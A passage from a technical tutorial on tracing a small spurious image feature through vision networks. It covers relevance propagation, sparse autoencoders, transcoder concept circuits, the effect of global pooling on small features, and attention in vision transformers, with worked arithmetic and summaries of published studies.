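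These percentages are for late layers only, and the rising IoU figures do not measure the size of the bias. Schwalbe and colleagues found that changing the backgrounds had very similar effects at all depths, so moving to an earlier layer is unlikely to solve the problem. Fitting the directions on images with random backgrounds helped more, improving the scores on new backgrounds with little or no loss on the original ones. One replacement background per image was enough.

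In ISIC, patches appear only beside benign lesions, so a direction fitted to ordinary ISIC images may partly encode benign lesions as well as the patch. A map of this direction could then show high values over a smooth mole with no patch beside it. Fitting the direction on balanced pairs removes the correlation between patches and benign lesions that could cause this error.

### Passing relevance backwards

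An activation map shows where a feature is strong, but not what contributed to a particular output. *Layer-wise relevance propagation* starts with an output score and divides it among the activations that produced it. If a unit's share, called its relevance, is 10, and the unit receives 60% of its input from one lower unit and 40% from another, a simple rule gives them 6 and 4. The method repeats this layer by layer down to the pixels. Rules used in practice treat negative contributions and attention separately, but most aim to keep the total the same from layer to layer.

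*Concept Relevance Propagation*, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2023, restricts the backward pass to chosen channels. It passes relevance from a class score back to the layer of interest, sets the relevance of all other channels there to zero, and passes the remainder back to the pixels. For example, a "benign" score of 5.0 might have 1.5 points passing through channel 300 of the last block. If 1.2 of those 1.5 points end up inside the coloured square, then 80% of the relevance through this channel comes from the square, and this route accounts for 1.2 of the 5.0 points. Repeating the calculation at several blocks shows which channels carry the square's contribution, according to the chosen propagation rule.

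The same idea works for a concept direction. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) multiply each activation by the corresponding weight of the direction and pass these products down to the pixels as relevance. The products add up to the score w · h, so the heatmap shows which pixels are evidence that the feature is present. The researchers tested this with two inserted artefacts whose locations they knew: a timestamp in images of the digestive tract, and a black circle in ISIC images that imitates the view through a microscope. They measured the share of relevance inside the true mask and, after converting the heatmap into a mask, its IoU with the true mask.

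In VGG16 and ResNet-50, middle layers located the timestamp best and earlier layers located the circle best. The best layer for locating an artefact was sometimes not the best for finding the images that contained it. The circle had a low IoU at every layer because the relevance was concentrated along its border. This is a limitation of IoU, since a network can recognise a circle from its edge. The share of relevance inside the mask does not penalise a heatmap for leaving out the interior. For the coloured square, it is therefore worth reporting both IoU and this share, and using separate images to choose the layer.

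A heatmap computed from a concept direction can mark the square perfectly even if the classifier doesn't use the square, because the calculation doesn't include the class score. A heatmap computed from the class score is better evidence of use, but it still depends on the rule for dividing relevance and cannot replace an intervention. A feature can also matter without having a region to mark. Pahde and colleagues' examples include slight colour or brightness shifts between scanners.

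Relevance can also link concepts at different layers. The *Visual Concept Connectome*, by Kowal and colleagues (2024), finds concepts separately at each layer and then connects them. Kim and colleagues describe the result as a summary for a whole class, and have built a graph that can also follow the evidence in a single image. At each layer, they collect one activation vector from each of 50,000 images, find recurring directions among these vectors, and estimate how much each earlier direction contributes to each later one. *Integrated gradients* was the most faithful of the attribution methods they compared. It adds up the later concept's response as the earlier activations move in small steps from a baseline to their actual values.

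The vectors in the graph come from one position in each image, chosen with a probability proportional to its contribution to the output. This is meant to avoid filling the graph with uninformative sky and grass. A background that the classifier relies on should still be sampled often, but a square that can be decoded from the layer and isn't used by the classifier might hardly appear. Its absence from the graph would then be weak evidence that the layer doesn't contain it.

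### Splitting activations with sparse autoencoders

Concept directions require someone to decide in advance what to look for. A *sparse autoencoder* instead learns a large set of directions from the activations themselves. For an activation vector h, it computes

z = ReLU(W<sub>e</sub>(h − b)), ĥ = W<sub>d</sub>z + b′

where z has many more entries than h and ĥ is the reconstruction. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the second pushes most entries of z to zero, so that each image patch activates only a few features. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains on patch activations drawn at random from one layer of a vision transformer, after subtracting their mean and scaling each vector to length 1.

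To trace the coloured square, one would run pairs of images, with and without the square, through the network and search each layer separately for features that are active only when the square is present. Such a feature may not exist, because a small, rare square barely affects the reconstruction error, and the autoencoder may spread it over several features or omit it. If a linear probe can detect the square at a layer where no such feature appears, the autoencoder has failed to capture it as a feature.

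One remedy is to reserve some features for concepts chosen in advance. In *Concept-SAE*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained these features to predict whether a concept is present and where it is, and left other features free to capture the rest. They tested the localisation on a ResNet-18 trained to classify the gender of people in photographs. They reconstructed the network's activations using only the features reserved for facial concepts, then divided the error over the background by the error over the face. This *localisation ratio* should exceed 1 if those features reconstruct the face better than the background.

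The ratio was 1.472 at layer 5, 1.402 at layer 7 and 1.395 at layer 9. A comparison method that learned only whether each concept was present scored 1.019, 0.982 and 1.002, so location information made a clear difference. Ding and colleagues left out deeper layers because they consider the features there too spatially mixed to locate clearly. That is plausible for a small part of a face, but their ratios barely fall between layers 7 and 9. Schwalbe and colleagues also got their highest IoU in late layers, though mostly for whole objects, which may stay locatable on a grid too coarse for an eye or a small colour patch. The depth at which localisation fails therefore needs to be measured for the feature in question.

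### When a feature lights up the wrong patch

People usually label a sparse autoencoder's features by looking at the patches where they are most active. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) show that this can be misleading in CLIP, a model trained to match images with their captions. One feature, which they call "Despair", was most active at a token over background floor. When they passed relevance back from the feature to the pixels, this highlighted some spilled pills. The feature was active only when the pills appeared together with a frowning face.

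They tested such explanations by starting with a blank image and adding patches of the original in order of importance. If the order is right, the feature should quickly become active again. Adding patches in order of relevance restored the activation much better than adding the most active patches first. Of the four attribution methods they tried, a version of relevance propagation adapted to attention did best. The test intervenes on the image itself, but a blank image with a few patches is very different from the photographs the model saw in training.

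Han and colleagues then manually inspected the first 100 features at each layer of a large CLIP transformer and counted those whose most active patches did not match the patches that caused the activation. These mismatched features were rare before layer 9, where all of them were active only in the CLS token. Their share peaked at about 14% at layer 22. The exact figure is uncertain because it rests on subjective judgements about 100 features, but the increase with depth is to be expected as attention mixes information across the image.

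In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) measure a related property without inspecting each feature visually. They enlarge an image by one row and one column of patches and take two crops offset by one patch in each direction. The patches in the overlap have identical pixels in both crops, but different positions and slightly different surroundings. For each feature, they calculate how far its activation moves across these shared patches, as a fraction of the diagonal, and average this over the five images that activate it most. The activation should stay in place if the feature is tied to a visible detail, but it can jump to a distant patch if the feature reflects the whole image.

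In the last layer of CLIP's ViT-B/16, Ro and colleagues classified 7,247 of 24,576 features (29%) as global because of how much they moved. These features are active mostly on a few patch tokens with unusually large vectors. To compare the two groups, the researchers subtracted each group's contribution from the patch tokens and trained new linear probes on what was left.

| Features removed | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation score |
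|---|---|---|
| None | 74.8% | 25.9 |
| Local | 64.9% | 11.7 |
| Global | 75.5% | 26.0 |

The segmentation score measures how well a probe can label individual pixels, which depends heavily on local information. The classification result varied more between models. In a larger CLIP model with a higher image resolution, removing the local features raised ImageNet accuracy from 80.7% to 82.9%, while the segmentation score still fell from 24.9 to 15.5. The global features were therefore enough for that model to classify images well, even though their location on the grid was unstable.

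An analyst who compares a feature's map with the mask could wrongly reject a global feature that responds to the coloured square but is most active at a patch of plain skin. The analyst could also wrongly accept a feature that is most active on the square but depends mainly on the lesion. Shifting the image by one patch helps to identify unstable features, and adding or removing the square alone shows whether a feature depends on the square.

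### Measuring which features drive later ones

Sparse autoencoders describe one layer at a time, so linking their features requires a further calculation. A *cross-layer transcoder* includes the links in its structure. It approximates the MLP steps of a transformer with sparse features that can contribute to several later layers:

z<sup>l</sup> = φ(W<sub>enc</sub><sup>l</sup> x<sup>l</sup>), ŷ<sup>l</sup> = Σ<sub>i≤l</sub> W<sub>dec</sub><sup>i→l</sup> z<sup>i</sup>

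Here x<sup>l</sup> is the input to the MLP at layer l, φ keeps only a few features active, and ŷ<sup>l</sup> approximates the MLP's output. Each ŷ<sup>l</sup> is therefore a sum of contributions from layer l and all earlier layers. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) use the projection formula from the receptive-field calculation to find each layer's share of this sum.

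In CLIP, the reconstruction at patch tokens relied mainly on features from the same layer, while the reconstruction at the CLS token drew on many earlier layers. Keeping only the contributions of the four highest-scoring layers out of twelve recovered the original model's accuracy, and removing the highest-scoring layer reduced it substantially. For one CLIP model, the best variant explained at least 96% of the variance in the first and last layers, but about 86% in the layers around 7 to 9. A small square could easily be part of the unexplained 14%, so the reconstruction needs to be checked separately with paired images.

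Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, use transcoders to build two kinds of graph, which they call concept circuits. For a single image, the strength of a link is the earlier feature's activation multiplied by the later feature's sensitivity to it. They add up the links over all token positions to keep the graph readable, so it no longer shows where in the image a feature was. When they kept only the most important features and replaced the rest with their average values, these graphs preserved more of CLIP's class scores than graphs built from sparse autoencoders.

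The *global concept circuit* is meant to describe the model in general. Its starting point is the learned weights alone. An earlier feature s has decoder vectors that determine what it adds to later layers, and a later feature t has an encoder vector that determines what activates it. The raw weight of the link is the dot product of the two, with the decoder vectors added up over the layers in between:

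w<sub>s→t</sub> = (Σ<sub>l</sub> d<sub>s,l</sub>) · e<sub>t</sub>

Many unrelated features have large raw weights between them, a problem that Chen and colleagues call interference. They therefore multiply each raw weight by the fraction of cases in which both features are active. In an invented example, a raw weight of 2.0 between features that are active together 1% of the time becomes 0.02, while a raw weight of 0.3 between features active together 40% of the time becomes 0.12.

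To check these links, they took the ten upstream features with the largest weights in the circuit for each of 50 ImageNet classes, and replaced each feature's value with its average. In the table, DINO is a transformer trained on images without labels, and the supervised model is an ordinary ViT trained on ImageNet.

| Features replaced | CLIP | DINO | Supervised ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
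| Ten at random | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Ten largest by raw weight | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Ten largest by joint activity alone | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Ten largest by the combined weight | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

The combined weight picked out features that matter for accuracy better than either part alone, most clearly in CLIP.

Chen and colleagues also use the global circuit to flag spurious links automatically. They identify a late concept that strongly influences a class's score, then look for earlier concepts that are strongly linked to it but rarely active with it in images of that class. They reason that the model's score for a class should not depend on a concept that is usually absent from images of that class. In the supervised ViT, this method flagged graffiti for freight cars and bird feeders for hummingbirds.

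The evidence for the flag is much weaker than for the circuit as a whole, and consists of earlier researchers having found the same two associations. The ablation test doesn't validate the flag, because the combined weight favours concepts that are often active together, while the flag marks pairs that rarely are. Chen and colleagues also regard a large raw weight between such pairs as possible interference. A rare concept can keep a high combined weight only if its raw weight is very large, or if it is active with the target more often in the data used for the weighting than in the images of the class. A flagged link therefore still needs testing.

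The choice of images also matters because Chen and colleagues define a spurious concept as one that rarely accompanies the class in unbiased data. They combine images from three datasets to approximate such data. If measured on the Waterbirds training set, water would be strongly linked to waterbirds and often active together with them, so Chen and colleagues would classify it as a causal concept. The colour patches in ISIC pose a similar problem because they are common in benign images. The flag can only work for these features if the images come from a source where the correlation is weaker.

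Chen and colleagues tested their single-image circuits on Waterbirds, using a linear probe on CLIP. Some features appeared in the circuit for only one of the two backgrounds. Replacing these with their average values raised accuracy for waterbirds on land from 48% to 71% and lowered it for landbirds on land from 98% to 95%. Replacing the same number of randomly chosen, strongly active features lowered accuracy for waterbirds on land to 22%, so the effect depended on which features were replaced. This result supports the single-image circuits but does not test the global flag.

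The method's handling of attention is also a weakness when the feature is small and local. Transcoders approximate only the MLP steps, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits reflect attention only indirectly. The formula for the global weight contains no attention weights. It can link a feature for the coloured square to later features at the same patch token, but it does not describe the transfer to the CLS token, on which the class scores depend.

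## What does global pooling do to a small feature?

ResNet-50 averages each channel over the 49 positions of its last feature map, so a response at one position adds only a forty-ninth of its value to the result. The response can be hard to detect in this average because the values at the other 48 positions vary from image to image. Dividing by 49 does not itself lose information, since the next layer could multiply the result by 49. If a channel were exactly zero everywhere in images without the coloured square, even a tiny positive average would be enough to detect the square.

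### The arithmetic of dilution

Suppose the square raises a channel by A at k of the N positions. The channel's average then rises by

Δ = Ak / N

Let s be the standard deviation of this average across images without the square. The *detectability* of the square is the ratio of the two:

d = Δ / s

If the averages are normally distributed with the same spread in both kinds of image, the best threshold correctly classifies a fraction Φ(d/2) of a balanced test set, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This fraction is 50% at d = 0, 69% at d = 1 and 98% at d = 4.

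The spread s depends on how closely the positions vary together. If each position has standard deviation σ and every pair of positions has correlation ρ, then

s² = σ² × [1 + (N − 1)ρ] / N

In ResNet-50, N is 49, and k is 1 if the square lines up with the grid and affects only the cell it covers. The table uses A = 5σ, a strong response, and gives the rise and spread in units of σ.

| What the classifier reads | Rise | Spread | d | Accuracy |
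|---|---|---|---|---|
| The square's own cell | 5 | 1 | 5 | 99% |
| The average, if positions vary independently | 0.102 | 0.143 | 0.71 | 64% |
| The average, if positions correlate at 0.2 | 0.102 | 0.465 | 0.22 | 54% |
| 100 such averages, each correlated at 0.2 over positions | 10.2 in total | 4.65 in total | 2.2 | 86% |

Values at different positions in a photograph vary together because lighting, skin tone and focus affect the whole image. Averaging cancels the independent part of this variation but not the shared part, so a correlation of only 0.2 between positions cuts d to less than a third of what it would be if they varied independently. A finer grid of 196 positions, four of them covered by the square, would raise d only to 0.23.

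The last row shows d for 100 channels, assuming that they respond equally to the square and that their averages vary independently. Summing the averages multiplies the rise by 100 but the spread by only 10. Real channels overlap, and if their averages had a pairwise correlation of 0.2, d would be 0.48 instead of 2.2.

A classifier can also improve on a single channel by subtraction. Suppose a second channel has the same shared variation as the first but does not respond to the square. Subtracting its average removes the shared part and raises d from 0.22 to 0.56. In general, the best linear rule reaches

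d² = δᵀ Σ<sup>−1</sup> δ

where δ is the vector of rises in all the channels and Σ is the covariance matrix of their averages. A single diluted channel therefore doesn't prove that the square is missing from the embedding.

The value of k also depends on the network, because k counts the positions that respond rather than the positions the square covers. If the convolutions spread the response so that the eight neighbouring cells each rise by 2σ, the total over the grid is 21σ instead of 5σ, and d becomes 0.92. For a Waterbirds background, k is large even without this spreading. A background that raises a channel by only 1σ at 30 of the 49 positions has a d of 1.3, six times that of the square without spreading.

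### Averaging features or averaging scores

The classification layer is linear, so it makes no difference whether the network averages the activations first and then computes the score of class c, or computes a score at every position and then averages the scores:

w<sub>c</sub> · (1/N) Σ<sub>p</sub> h<sub>p</sub> + b<sub>c</sub> = (1/N) Σ<sub>p</sub> (w<sub>c</sub> · h<sub>p</sub> + b<sub>c</sub>)

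Here h<sub>p</sub> is the vector of activations at position p. A *class activation map* plots w<sub>c</sub> · h<sub>p</sub> at each position to show how much each cell adds to the class score. For this kind of network, the map breaks the score down exactly by cell. It can't show which pixels caused a cell's response, because each cell draws on a wide region of the image.

The identity also shows why a feature's area alone doesn't determine whether it survives. Suppose 48 cells each favour "malignant" over "benign" by 0.5 points, and the cell with the coloured square favours "benign" by 30. The average margin for "malignant" is (48 × 0.5 − 30) / 49 = −0.12, so the prediction is "benign" even though 48 of the 49 cells favour "malignant". If the square's cell favoured "benign" by only 20 points, the average would be +0.08 and the prediction would be "malignant".

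Training can produce such extreme values when they reduce the loss. In ISIC, every training image with a patch is benign, so training on these images raises the benign score partly through the channels that respond to the patch. Over many steps, this can raise d by increasing A, reducing the same channels' activity elsewhere, or making more channels respond to the patch. A linear probe fitted to a frozen network that learned a different task can reweight the existing channels but can't change how they respond.

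In *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography*, Muthyala, Yin and colleagues (2026) inserted tiny dots, squares and diagonal lines into half of a large set of chest X-rays, each 1,024 pixels wide. The smallest mark was a dot with a radius of one pixel, about 0.0003% of the image. A ResNet-50 fine-tuned to find the marks reached an AUC between 0.97 and 0.99 on one of the datasets, even though it averages over all positions before classifying. Linear probes on the summary vectors of five frozen vision transformers mostly scored near 0.50 on the same marks, with a best result of 0.60.

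As Muthyala and colleagues acknowledge, the models in this comparison also differ in architecture, pretraining data and training objective. They therefore also tested a frozen ResNet-50, which scored 0.50, but that test used small blurred patches instead of the dots and lines. No single comparison isolates the effect of fine-tuning. Still, the results show that average pooling can pass on a tiny feature when training has adapted the network to it.

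### Other ways to pool

Averaging is only one way to turn a grid into a vector. *Max pooling* keeps the largest value of each channel. *Log-average-exp pooling* lies between the maximum and the mean:

LAE(x; t) = t log[(1/N) Σ<sub>p</sub> exp(x<sub>p</sub> / t)]

Log-average-exp approaches the maximum as the temperature t approaches zero, and the mean as t grows. If one cell has the value 5 and the other 48 are zero, the mean is 0.10, log-average-exp at t = 1 is 1.39, and the maximum is 5. *Attention pooling* computes a weighted average Σ<sub>p</sub> a<sub>p</sub>h<sub>p</sub>, in which the weights add up to 1 and depend on the content of each position. Each weight a<sub>p</sub> is exp(r<sub>p</sub>) divided by the sum of these exponentials over all positions, where r<sub>p</sub> is a relevance score computed for position p.

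The next table shows the results of applying these operators to one channel in the case above, with A = 5σ, the feature in one of 49 cells, and a correlation of 0.2 between positions. The temperature is in units of σ. The accuracies are calculated for normally distributed values, not measured in an experiment.

| Pooling | Accuracy of the best threshold |
|---|---|
| Average | 54% |
| Log-average-exp, t = 1 | about 84% |
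| Attention, if the square's relevance score is 3 higher than the rest | 93% |
| Max | 97% |
| Attention, if the square's relevance score is 3 lower than the rest | 50% |

Attention pooling can give the square's cell more or less weight than averaging does, depending on the cell's relevance score. The cell gets 30% of the total weight if its score is 3 points above the rest, and 0.1% if its score is 3 points below, compared with 2% under averaging.

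Max pooling works well here because nothing else in the image produces a response comparable to the square's. If a ruler or a reflection raised the same channel by 5σ in half of the images, the maximum would often be high without the square. Max pooling also takes each channel's value from whichever cell is highest, so one embedding can combine values from many cells, and the identity in the previous subsection no longer holds. A weighted form of the identity holds for attention pooling, with a<sub>p</sub> in place of 1/N.

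*LogAvgExp Provides a Principled and Performant Global Pooling Operator* (Lowe, Trappenberg and Oore, 2021) justifies its operator by treating each activation as the log-odds that a feature is present at that position. The logarithm of the sum of exponentials then acts as an "or", so the output is high if the feature is present anywhere. Dividing the sum by the number of positions before taking the logarithm stops the output from growing with the size of the grid.

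They tested the operator on the small pictures of CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, training 30 networks for each setting. With one trainable temperature, the error rate fell from 5.26% to 4.98% on CIFAR-10 and from 22.16% to 21.55% on CIFAR-100. With the temperature fixed at 1, CIFAR-100 showed no improvement. The objects in these pictures are usually large, so the dilution formula predicts small gains, and the test provides little evidence about tiny features.

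Brothers (2025) analyses the same choice for transformers in *Robust Noise Attenuation via Adaptive Pooling of Transformer Outputs*, using a different measure. He divides the tokens into k signal tokens, on which the correct answer depends, and N − k noise tokens. The *signal loss* of a pooling method is the mean squared distance between the pooled vector and the signal tokens. The ideal method averages the signal tokens and gives the noise tokens zero weight. Average pooling achieves this only if there are no noise tokens or the noise tokens have the same mean as the signal tokens. Max pooling achieves it only if there is a single signal token and it has the highest value in every channel.

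Brothers then derives limits on how far attention pooling can fall short of the ideal. They depend on the margin M, the gap between the lowest relevance score of any signal token and the highest of any noise token. With a single signal token, its weight is at least

1 / [1 + (N − 1)e<sup>−M</sup>]

For 49 positions, a margin of 3 guarantees 30% of the weight and a margin of 6 guarantees 89%. The margin needed for a given weight grows only with the logarithm of the number of positions, so attention can in principle put most of its weight on one patch out of thousands. This applies only if the model has already learned to score the signal tokens higher, which is the hard part.

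To test the analysis, Brothers trained small transformers to find the mean of the k points nearest to a marked point in a set of 128 random points. When between 3% and 25% of the points mattered, the error of attention pooling was at most about a tenth that of the other methods. The attention pool used the marked point as its query, so the query was certain to be a relevant token. Among the other methods, max pooling did best when the fewest points mattered, and average pooling did best when at least half of them did. A CLS token was slightly worse than average pooling at every proportion of relevant points tested.

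On photographs, the advantage of attention pooling was smaller and depended on the query. Brothers trained vision transformers from scratch on CIFAR-100 and got accuracies of 55.6% with a CLS token, 59.6% with average pooling and 60.6% with max pooling. Attention pooling reached 61.2% when the query came from the centre of the picture, but 57.1% when it came from a corner. These models are tiny by current standards, so the ranking of the pooling methods may not carry over to large pretrained transformers.

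A task in the same study shows how max pooling fails. In a simple grid game, the goal is always a white pixel, the highest possible value in every colour channel. Max pooling gave the best results when the network received only the pixels that contained objects, but the worst when the network also received the light grey background. Brothers suggests that the grey was too close to white.

None of these operators distinguishes spurious features from core ones. In Brothers's terms, the ISIC colour patch is a signal token during training because it predicts the training label. A pooling method that preserves small lesions better will probably also preserve small colour patches better.

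### How small can a feature be and still be learned?

In *Needles in Haystacks* (2019), Pawlowski, Bhooshan and colleagues made early measurements of this limit by training convolutional networks to find one small object among distractors. In their first dataset, half of the images contained one handwritten 3, and the rest contained none. The 3 was always 28 by 28 pixels, but the canvas ranged from 64 by 64 to 1,024 by 1,024, so the 3 covered between 19.1% and 0.075% of the image. They added more distractor digits as the canvas grew, from 2 on the smallest to 400 on the largest. The networks received only a label for the whole image.

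With about 11,000 training images, the best networks reached reasonable accuracy when the digit covered more than 0.3% of the image. In a second dataset, made from microscope images of lymph-node tissue, the cancer had to cover more than about 1% of the image. Below these limits, accuracy was poor or no better than chance.

The limits depended partly on the amount of training data. Pawlowski and colleagues varied the number of training images from 1,400 to 22,552, and more data helped most when the digit was small. The number of images needed for a given accuracy rose rapidly as the digit's share of the image fell. On the digit task, networks with more channels also did better, particularly when the digit was small.

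The choice of pooling mattered little for large digits, but max pooling gave the best accuracy for small ones. At the smallest sizes, some networks could not even fit the training images, although the same networks could memorise equally many images of random noise. Max pooling was the least prone to this, probably because it adjusts each channel only through the position with the highest value, while average pooling spreads the adjustment equally over the digit and all the clutter.

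On the tissue images, average and attention pooling instead did best at the smallest sizes. This is weaker evidence, because the training sets for that size range contained only 33 to 173 distinct lesions, but it fits the arithmetic above. A digit 3 is a distinct object that is either present or absent, whereas cancerous tissue may differ from healthy tissue by many slight changes in texture, which an average can add up.

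These limits can't serve as general thresholds, because the fine-tuned ResNet-50 found a dot covering only 0.0003% of an X-ray. The digit networks had to tell a 3 from hundreds of other digits made of similar strokes, which raises the spread s, while the X-rays had no inserted distractors. The ResNet-50 also started from pretrained weights, and the X-ray dataset had 112,120 images. The coloured square covers 2% of the photograph, which is above both of the 2019 limits.

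### Losses before the final pool

A network combines neighbouring pixels long before its last layer. Even before that, the resizing discussed earlier can shrink a mark to less than a pixel wide. A 4-pixel mark on a 1,024-pixel X-ray is about 0.9 pixels wide after the image is resized to 224 pixels.

Convolutional networks then shrink the grid by moving each filter more than one position at a time. The size of this step is called the *stride*. With a stride of 2 in each direction, a layer computes only a quarter of the outputs it would with a stride of 1. Lowe and colleagues argue that this loses little information because neighbouring activations are highly correlated. That is reasonable for an object many pixels wide, but a feature of one or two pixels may not be duplicated at neighbouring positions.

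Filter size also affects whether a small response is lost. When ResNet-50's 3 by 3 filters move in steps of 2, they still cover every position, but the 1 by 1 filters on its skip connections cover only one in four. A small response can therefore fall between the positions the skip connection covers and be passed on only through the 3 by 3 filters.

A vision transformer first aggregates pixels when it turns each patch into a token. In ViT-B/16, a token has as many entries as a patch has pixel values, so this step need not lose any information. But a mark of 4 by 4 pixels fills only 16 of the patch's 256 pixels, and it has to stand out against the texture of the other 240. The dilution formula applies again, except that each token entry is a weighted sum of the pixel values instead of a plain average.

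Muthyala and colleagues inserted marks into images after resizing, at the resolution each transformer receives. They could not detect 4-pixel marks even from the patch tokens at the marks' location. For marks of 16 and 32 pixels, probes on those tokens reached AUCs between 0.69 and 0.99, compared with 0.51 to 0.90 for the models' summary vectors. So a feature smaller than a patch can disappear before any global pooling, while one that fills a patch or more tends to survive until the summary step.

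### Location can survive the average

The average of a channel doesn't change if its 49 values swap places, but a network can still preserve a feature's location through pooling by using different channels for different places. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*. They put a small CIFAR-10 picture in one cell of an otherwise black grid and trained a ResNet-18 to identify the cell. The last convolutional layer had one channel per cell, and each channel's average served directly as that cell's score. Accuracy was 100% for grids of 3 by 3, 5 by 5 and 7 by 7.

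In a second version, the network shuffled the channels between pooling and the classification layer. Location accuracy fell to about 79% on the 3 by 3 grid, 38% on the 5 by 5 grid and 21% on the 7 by 7 grid, so location is mostly encoded in which channels are active. When the task was to name the object, shuffling reduced accuracy less, from about 82% to between 70% and 74%. Islam and colleagues conclude that object identity depends much less on channel order. However, these networks were trained with shuffling, so the result shows that a network can learn a code that withstands it, and ordinary networks may not use such a code.

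The first version learned to report location, unlike an ordinary classifier, so Islam and colleagues repeated the test on a frozen ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. They trained a linear map at each position and averaged its outputs, which by the identity above is equivalent to a linear probe on the pooled vector. The probe could still decode the location. The test is easy because it uses a single picture on a black background, so it doesn't show how much location information would survive in a cluttered photograph.

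Global average pooling does not necessarily stop a network from using the location of a spurious feature. In the earlier digits example, even numbers have a white patch in the bottom left corner and odd numbers have one in the bottom right. A network can learn one channel for a patch on the left and another for a patch on the right. Moving the patch to the other corner tests whether the network uses this shortcut. Adding or removing the patch does not isolate the effect of location, because it changes presence and location together.

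Islam and colleagues also found that networks can depend on such channels. In a network that labels every pixel of a street scene, they identified the channels that changed most when they mirrored the image. Setting the top 500 of 2,048 to zero lowered the segmentation score from 74.0 to 64.7, while zeroing 500 random channels lowered it only to 70.5. Location is a useful cue in this task because road and sky appear in predictable places, so an image classifier might rely on it less.

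Training can also make the pooled vector encode location less strongly. Islam and colleagues penalised differences between the pooled vectors of two crops of the same image. On CIFAR-100, the share of images that kept their predicted class after a shift of up to 8 pixels rose from 70.1% to 85.6%, and accuracy stayed at 72.6%. The penalty should weaken a shortcut that depends on a patch's position, but the classifier could still rely on the presence of a patch that appears in both crops.

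### Small lesions in chest X-rays

Muthyala and colleagues provide the most detailed recent evidence on where a small feature disappears, using almost 493,000 chest X-rays from three collections. They ran each image once through a frozen transformer and compared three summaries of the last layer: the model's own summary vector, the average of all patch tokens, and the average of only the tokens that overlap a known region. The summary vector was the CLS token in four of the five models they tested and the output of an attention pool in the fifth, MedSigLIP, which was trained on medical images and text.

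Muthyala and colleagues blurred one square region of the X-ray and varied its width to find the size at which the summary loses a feature. At 16 pixels wide (0.024% of the image), linear probes on the summary vectors had AUCs between 0.500 and 0.506. At 64 pixels (0.39% of the image), the AUCs on one dataset ranged from 0.53 to 0.73, depending on the model. They conclude that the summaries lose features below about 0.1% of the image area. The average of all patch tokens did about as badly for the smallest marks, so the loss isn't specific to the CLS token.

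The models that did best at 64 pixels were also larger and had longer summary vectors, and Muthyala and colleagues caution that they can't separate these factors. The models also differ in input resolution. BiomedCLIP, one of the two weakest, takes images 224 pixels wide, so the 64-pixel region shrinks to 14 pixels, less than the width of a patch. MedSigLIP takes images twice as wide.

According to the study, averaging only the tokens at the known location raised the AUC to nearly 1.0, even for a 4-pixel blur. The figures for the smallest marks are doubtful. In the control with marks inserted after resizing, 4-pixel marks were undetectable at the same tokens, although the marks in the main experiment should have been even smaller after resizing. A ResNet-50 trained on a window around the 4-pixel blur also reached only 0.685. The paper defines the selected tokens only for images with a mark.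 If clean images were averaged over a different number of tokens, a probe could separate the two groups by that difference alone.

The results for real lesions don't have this problem. Muthyala and colleagues used 3,543 X-rays on which radiologists had drawn boxes around abnormalities. For each lesion type, they trained probes to distinguish the boxed regions from random regions of similar area in X-rays without that type of lesion. The table gives the average AUC over the five models.

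| Lesion | Typical share of image | Summary vector | All patch tokens | Tokens in the region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calcification | 0.07% | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| Nodule | 0.19% | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| Mass | 2.1% | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.97 |

Pooling over the region scored 0.12 to 0.39 higher for every model and lesion type. Part of the gain may come from the surroundings, because a random region can lie outside the lungs and the probe could score well partly by recognising places where lesions tend to occur. Taking random regions only from the lungs would be a stricter test. The method also needs a box around the lesion, which a system wouldn't have for a new patient, so Muthyala and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit.

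Probes using the summary vectors were no better at detecting masses than calcifications, even though a typical mass covers about 30 times the area of a typical calcification, and as much of the image as the coloured square. Lesion types also differ in contrast and shape, so comparing large and small lesions of the same type is a better test of the effect of size. When detecting whether an X-ray contained a given type of lesion at all, these probes scored higher on large lesions than on small ones in 14 of 15 combinations of model and lesion type, by an average of 0.12 in those 14.

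The pattern was less consistent in the comparison with random regions, where large lesions had the advantage in only 10 of the 15 combinations. Muthyala and colleagues attribute the five exceptions to small samples. But three of them concern nodules, the type with the most test examples, so sample size probably isn't the only factor.

These lesions are core features because they make the diagnosis true. The study therefore shows how a model's summary can lose a small feature, but not how a model uses a shortcut. The artificial marks weren't shortcuts either, since they had no connection with any disease in training. Adding them to test images changed the AUC of disease classifiers by 0.0013 or less on average. A mark of the same size that predicted the disease during fine-tuning could become much easier to detect, as the dots did for the fine-tuned ResNet-50.

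## How does a vision transformer carry a local feature into its summary token?

In ViT-B/16, the CLS token receives information from the patches only through attention. The coloured square's effect on the class scores therefore depends on which attention heads attend to it and what they copy.

In each attention step, every head h adds a vector to the CLS token:

z′<sub>CLS</sub> = z<sub>CLS</sub> + Σ<sub>h</sub> W<sub>h</sub> Σ<sub>t</sub> a<sub>h,t</sub> v<sub>h,t</sub>

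Here v<sub>h,t</sub> is a vector of length 64 that the head computes from token t, W<sub>h</sub> is a learned matrix that turns the result into a vector of length 768, and a<sub>h,t</sub> is the head's attention weight on token t. The weights are computed from match scores s<sub>h,t</sub> as in attention pooling, so they sum to 1 over the 197 tokens. Each score measures how well a token matches a vector that the head computes from the CLS token.

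Suppose a head would add 10 points to the "benign" score if all its attention went to the square's four tokens, and the other tokens contribute nothing through it. Suppose also that the other eleven heads together add 3 points to "malignant". If later layers pass these amounts on unchanged, the outcome depends on the match scores of the square's tokens.

| Match score of the square's tokens | Share of the head's attention | Points for "benign" from this head | Final margin for "benign" |
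|---|---|---|---|
| 5 above the rest | 75% | 7.5 | +4.5 |
| Same as the rest | 2.0% | 0.2 | −2.8 |
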